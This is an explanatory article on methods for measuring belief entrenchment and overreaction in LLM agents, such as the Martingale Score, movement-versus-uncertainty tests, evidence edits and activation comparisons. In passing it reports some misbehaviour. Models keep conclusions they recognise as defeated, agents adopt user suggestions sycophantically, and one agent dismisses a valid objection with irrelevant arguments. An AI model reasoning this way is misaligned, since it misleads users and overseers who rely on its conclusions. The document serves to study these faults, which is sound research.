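Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The error in the previous reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later readings used to calculate the change, so it no longer biases the result. When the researchers added noise to the beliefs of a simulated Bayesian, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

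The correction requires at least three readings per run and independent errors. A judge that rates every step of a run in one pass, as in the study by He and colleagues, may repeat the same error throughout. In that case the downward bias is smaller, but the correction is less reliable. If the errors were independent, the true slopes behind the positive scores would be higher than the published ones.

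### Models that overreact

With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best candidate in a large set, such as protein variants or chemical reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch to test and received the results from an existing dataset. The slope was negative at every step, whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry.

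The models that He and colleagues tested received no new evidence while they reasoned, whereas the models in this study received new measurements every round. A model may reinforce its existing view when it has only its own text to use, but revise it too readily when new data arrive.

However, a negative slope is as ambiguous as a positive one. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as later. If the models' guesses before they saw any data were overconfident, even a perfect reasoner would have made them less extreme after that batch.

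The same models also searched narrowly. They mentioned exploring in 92% of reasoning traces but mostly chose candidates close to ones they had already tested. An explicit instruction to explore did not change this. When the researchers removed the list of past results and gave an agent access to the data only through a statistical tool, it chose candidates about which less was known. An agent can respond strongly to the evidence it gets while limiting what evidence it gets, and the Martingale Score measures only how it responds.

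For the same reason, the score can miss lock-in, as in the earlier example of an agent that searches only the database logs and stays at 80%. A drift that is the same in every case doesn't affect the slope. If an agent becomes 10 points more confident in whatever the user suggests, regardless of its starting confidence, the drift appears in the constant. A researcher who suspects sycophancy should record each belief as confidence in the user's suggestion and check the constant as well as the slope.

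Developers could try to remove entrenchment through training. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a training method that brings a model's early predictions into line with its later ones, which moves the model closer to the martingale property. A model whose predictions never change also has that property, so developers would need to check accuracy as well as the score.

Another approach is to compare how a model updates its beliefs on a piece of evidence with the update that Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) did this for models that had only been pretrained, and found that larger ones were more consistent. But if the required update is calculated from the model's own estimate of how likely the evidence is, a model that misreads the evidence will still pass if it updates correctly on that misreading.

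### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a related test for people. It uses two quantities for a belief with probability p:

movement = the sum of (change in p)² over all changes

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a Bayesian, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. For example, before reading the incident report on the spare database, the agent is 80% confident, so its uncertainty is 0.16. There is a 24% chance that the report lowers its confidence to 33%, a movement of 0.218, and a 76% chance that it raises it to 95%, a movement of 0.022. The average movement is 0.069. Uncertainty after reading averages 0.091, so it also falls by 0.069 on average.

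An entrenched reasoner's beliefs move too little for the certainty it gains. In the example of the four faults, movement averages only 0.002, while uncertainty falls by an average of 0.022. A reasoner that overreacts shows too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 world events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. On average, these volunteers were more like the models in the chemistry experiments than like an entrenched reasoner.

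The researchers also simulated reasoners with a mild confirmation bias, which gave their existing belief too much weight at every update. With 30 series of beliefs, the test detected the bias 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the best test based on correlations between successive changes.

One run can provide evidence of overreaction but not of entrenchment. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, so a run with more movement than that is suspicious. Low movement in a single run is never suspicious, however low it is. For example, if an agent is waiting to see whether a repair will last a month and nothing fails, its confidence should rise slightly every day, with hardly any total movement. A researcher needs many runs to distinguish such a justified rise from one that would have occurred whatever happened.

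This test shares several weaknesses with the Martingale Score. Cautious first answers can look like entrenchment. Measurement error adds 2σ² to the movement at each step, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would add 0.02 and exactly hide the entrenchment in the four-fault example. The test also can't detect any error in a move that starts from 50%, so a reasoner that always went from 50% to 75% would pass.

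A reasoner that never sees a piece of evidence, or ignores it, can also pass this test, because its beliefs look like those of a Bayesian who never received the evidence. Adding the truth to the end of each series of beliefs exposes the problem only in some cases. If an agent stops learning at 80% confidence in every investigation but is right in only half of them, the final jump to the truth produces an average movement of 0.34, far above its uncertainty of 0.16. If it is right in 80% of them, the average movement is exactly 0.16. Its confidence is then accurate on average, and its beliefs don't show that it could have learned more. To detect that, researchers have to examine or change the evidence.

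### Changing the evidence in a run

Researchers can resample a run with different evidence, but the answers also vary by chance, so each version needs many re-runs. A researcher needs about 90 re-runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 50% to 30%.

One option is to give the agent the same documents in different orders, as Xiao and Yu did with search results. If the documents are independent, their order shouldn't affect the agent's final belief. The prompt should state that the order is random, because an agent may otherwise reasonably trust a search engine's top result more than the others.

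Adding counter-evidence helps show where an agent went wrong. Suppose the shop's agent blamed the database and never opened the incident report. If the researcher inserts the report's full text and the agent now blames the payment library, the problem was that it hadn't found or read the evidence. If it still blames the database, the problem is how it weighs the evidence. An inserted document may have an unusually strong influence because it is recent and prominent, so the researcher should also re-run the agent several times with an irrelevant document of the same length in the same place.

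Removing counter-evidence is a useful test when the agent has already read it. If the agent is just as confident without the incident report, the report probably had little effect, though another document may make the same point or the agent's notes may still contain it. Removal can also create misleading evidence. In the *LiveBrowseComp* test, searches that found no support gave agents a good reason to doubt correct answers.

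Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built a larger test that adds evidence one fact at a time. A program writes logic puzzles about invented objects, using general rules that have exceptions, so models can't answer from memory. After each new fact, the model says whether a conclusion still follows. The researchers then calculate:

bias gap = accuracy when the fact supports the model's previous answer − accuracy when the fact defeats it

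Nearly all of the nine models tested had a positive gap in puzzles about default rules, which hold unless something contradicts them. Several models correctly identified that a new fact weakened the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway.

However, keeping an answer is easier than working out a new one. A model that always repeated its last answer would have the largest possible gap even if it didn't favor any particular conclusion. To check how much of the gap comes from the puzzles' difficulty, the researchers could give all the facts at once to an instance of the model that hasn't yet answered.

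A researcher can also vary the seeded hypothesis. In one version the user suggests the database, in another the payment library, and in a third the user makes no suggestion. Both suggestions are needed because an agent that adopts whatever it hears will appear accurate when the user is right. Some shift towards the suggestion is reasonable, and attributing the same opinion to a third person, as in BASIL, gives a rough idea of how much. If the agent's queries also change with the suggestion, the researcher should check whether they still return evidence on both sides.

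To test the influence of an agent's own earlier work, a researcher can compare two groups of fresh instances of the model over many runs. Both groups get the full instructions and every document, but only the second also gets the agent's earlier queries, notes and conclusions. Suppose the first group puts the database theory at 35% and the second at 75%. The agent's own words must account for the difference, since the two groups otherwise saw the same material.

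Fresh instances share the original agent's training, so if the false belief came from training, they will probably hold it too, and the comparison will show no difference. A model from another developer is a better check in that case, although it may have learned the same error from similar data.

### Comparing activations across runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for early commitment in a model's activations. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, 100 questions that it had to answer by searching, ten times each. At the fourth step of every run, they recorded the activations at the last token. They then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of runs on the same question and averaged the results.

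When runs on the same question had more similar activations, the number of steps they took varied less (correlation −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern. But runs that have read the same documents should have similar activations anyway, and the similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better (correlation −0.63). After the researchers adjusted for text similarity, activations had no detectable link with the variation. The correlation with activations also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

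With activations from three partial runs, a monitor could often predict which questions would produce consistent behaviour. Given one consistent and one variable question, it would rank them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure seems to come from an easier version of the task that left out the 60% of questions in the middle of the consistency range.

An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. If ten runs of the shop's agent all start with the same misleading query, their activations may be similar because they all missed the same evidence.

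Mehta and Datta found similar activations for questions that the model mostly answered correctly (0.90) and questions where it usually repeated the same wrong answer (0.93). Strict grading may partly explain the second group. The model appeared to get 23 questions wrong in all ten runs, but a more lenient method later graded 92% of its answers on 100 such questions as correct.

Their experiment with prompts is better evidence. At the third step, they told the agent either to commit to a strategy or to read a neutral text of the same length. The instruction to commit reduced variation in the number of steps by 28% compared with the neutral text, but accuracy was almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%. With neither addition, accuracy was 92.3%.

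Similar activations also can't show that an agent committed too soon. To test that, a researcher would have to give the agent good counter-evidence after it had settled on a conclusion and see whether the conclusion changed. The measure could help a researcher choose which runs to test this way.

### Reading the transcript and choosing a method

Sometimes a transcript shows entrenchment directly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent that tested a hypothesis on artificial data it had made. The agent concluded that no method could exceed 85% accuracy and that the hypothesis was therefore false. It considered the correct objection, that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with three arguments that didn't address it. An earlier version of its data had allowed 100% accuracy.

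A search log could not have revealed this entrenchment, because the agent had the counter-evidence and had described the problem. But a single transcript can't show whether a model does this systematically, and whoever reads it needs to know the subject well enough to recognize a bad argument. The model's stated reasoning can also mislead, so the reader should compare it with the agent's actions and the evidence the agent had.

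The methods detect different faults, and each can raise a false alarm:

| Method | Fault it can detect | What it needs | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | Beliefs that drift further in the direction they already lean | Beliefs from before and after reasoning in many cases | First answers were too cautious, and good reasoning corrected them |
| Movement against uncertainty | Confidence that grows with too little change of mind, or beliefs that swing too much | Series of beliefs from many runs | Cautious first answers look like entrenchment, and measurement error looks like overreaction |
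| Bias gap | Reading counter-evidence but keeping the answer | Puzzles with known answers at every step | Working out a new answer is harder than keeping the old one |
| Search log with labelled documents | Not finding or not opening counter-evidence | A record of which answer each document supports | The agent learned enough from the search snippet |
| Changing the order of evidence | Giving too much weight to what came first | Many re-runs with the same documents | The order was a real sign of quality |
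| Adding counter-evidence | Failure to find or read it, if the answer changes; failure to weigh it, if not | A recorded run that the researcher can edit | The inserted text was unusually prominent, or the agent had good reason to distrust it |
| Removing counter-evidence | Evidence that the agent read but did not use | A recorded run that the researcher can edit | Another document or note made the same point |
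| Reversing the seeded hypothesis | Searching for or adopting whatever the user suggests | Matched versions of the task | The user's opinion was useful evidence |
| Fresh instance with and without the history | Undue influence from the agent's own earlier words | The original instructions and every document | The history contained evidence that the other instance lacked |
| Activation similarity | Runs that settle early on the same course | Several runs and access to the model's activations | The runs agreed because the evidence was clear |
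| Reading the transcript | Bad arguments for dismissing counter-evidence | Written reasoning and a reader who knows the subject | The agent had a good reason that it did not write down |
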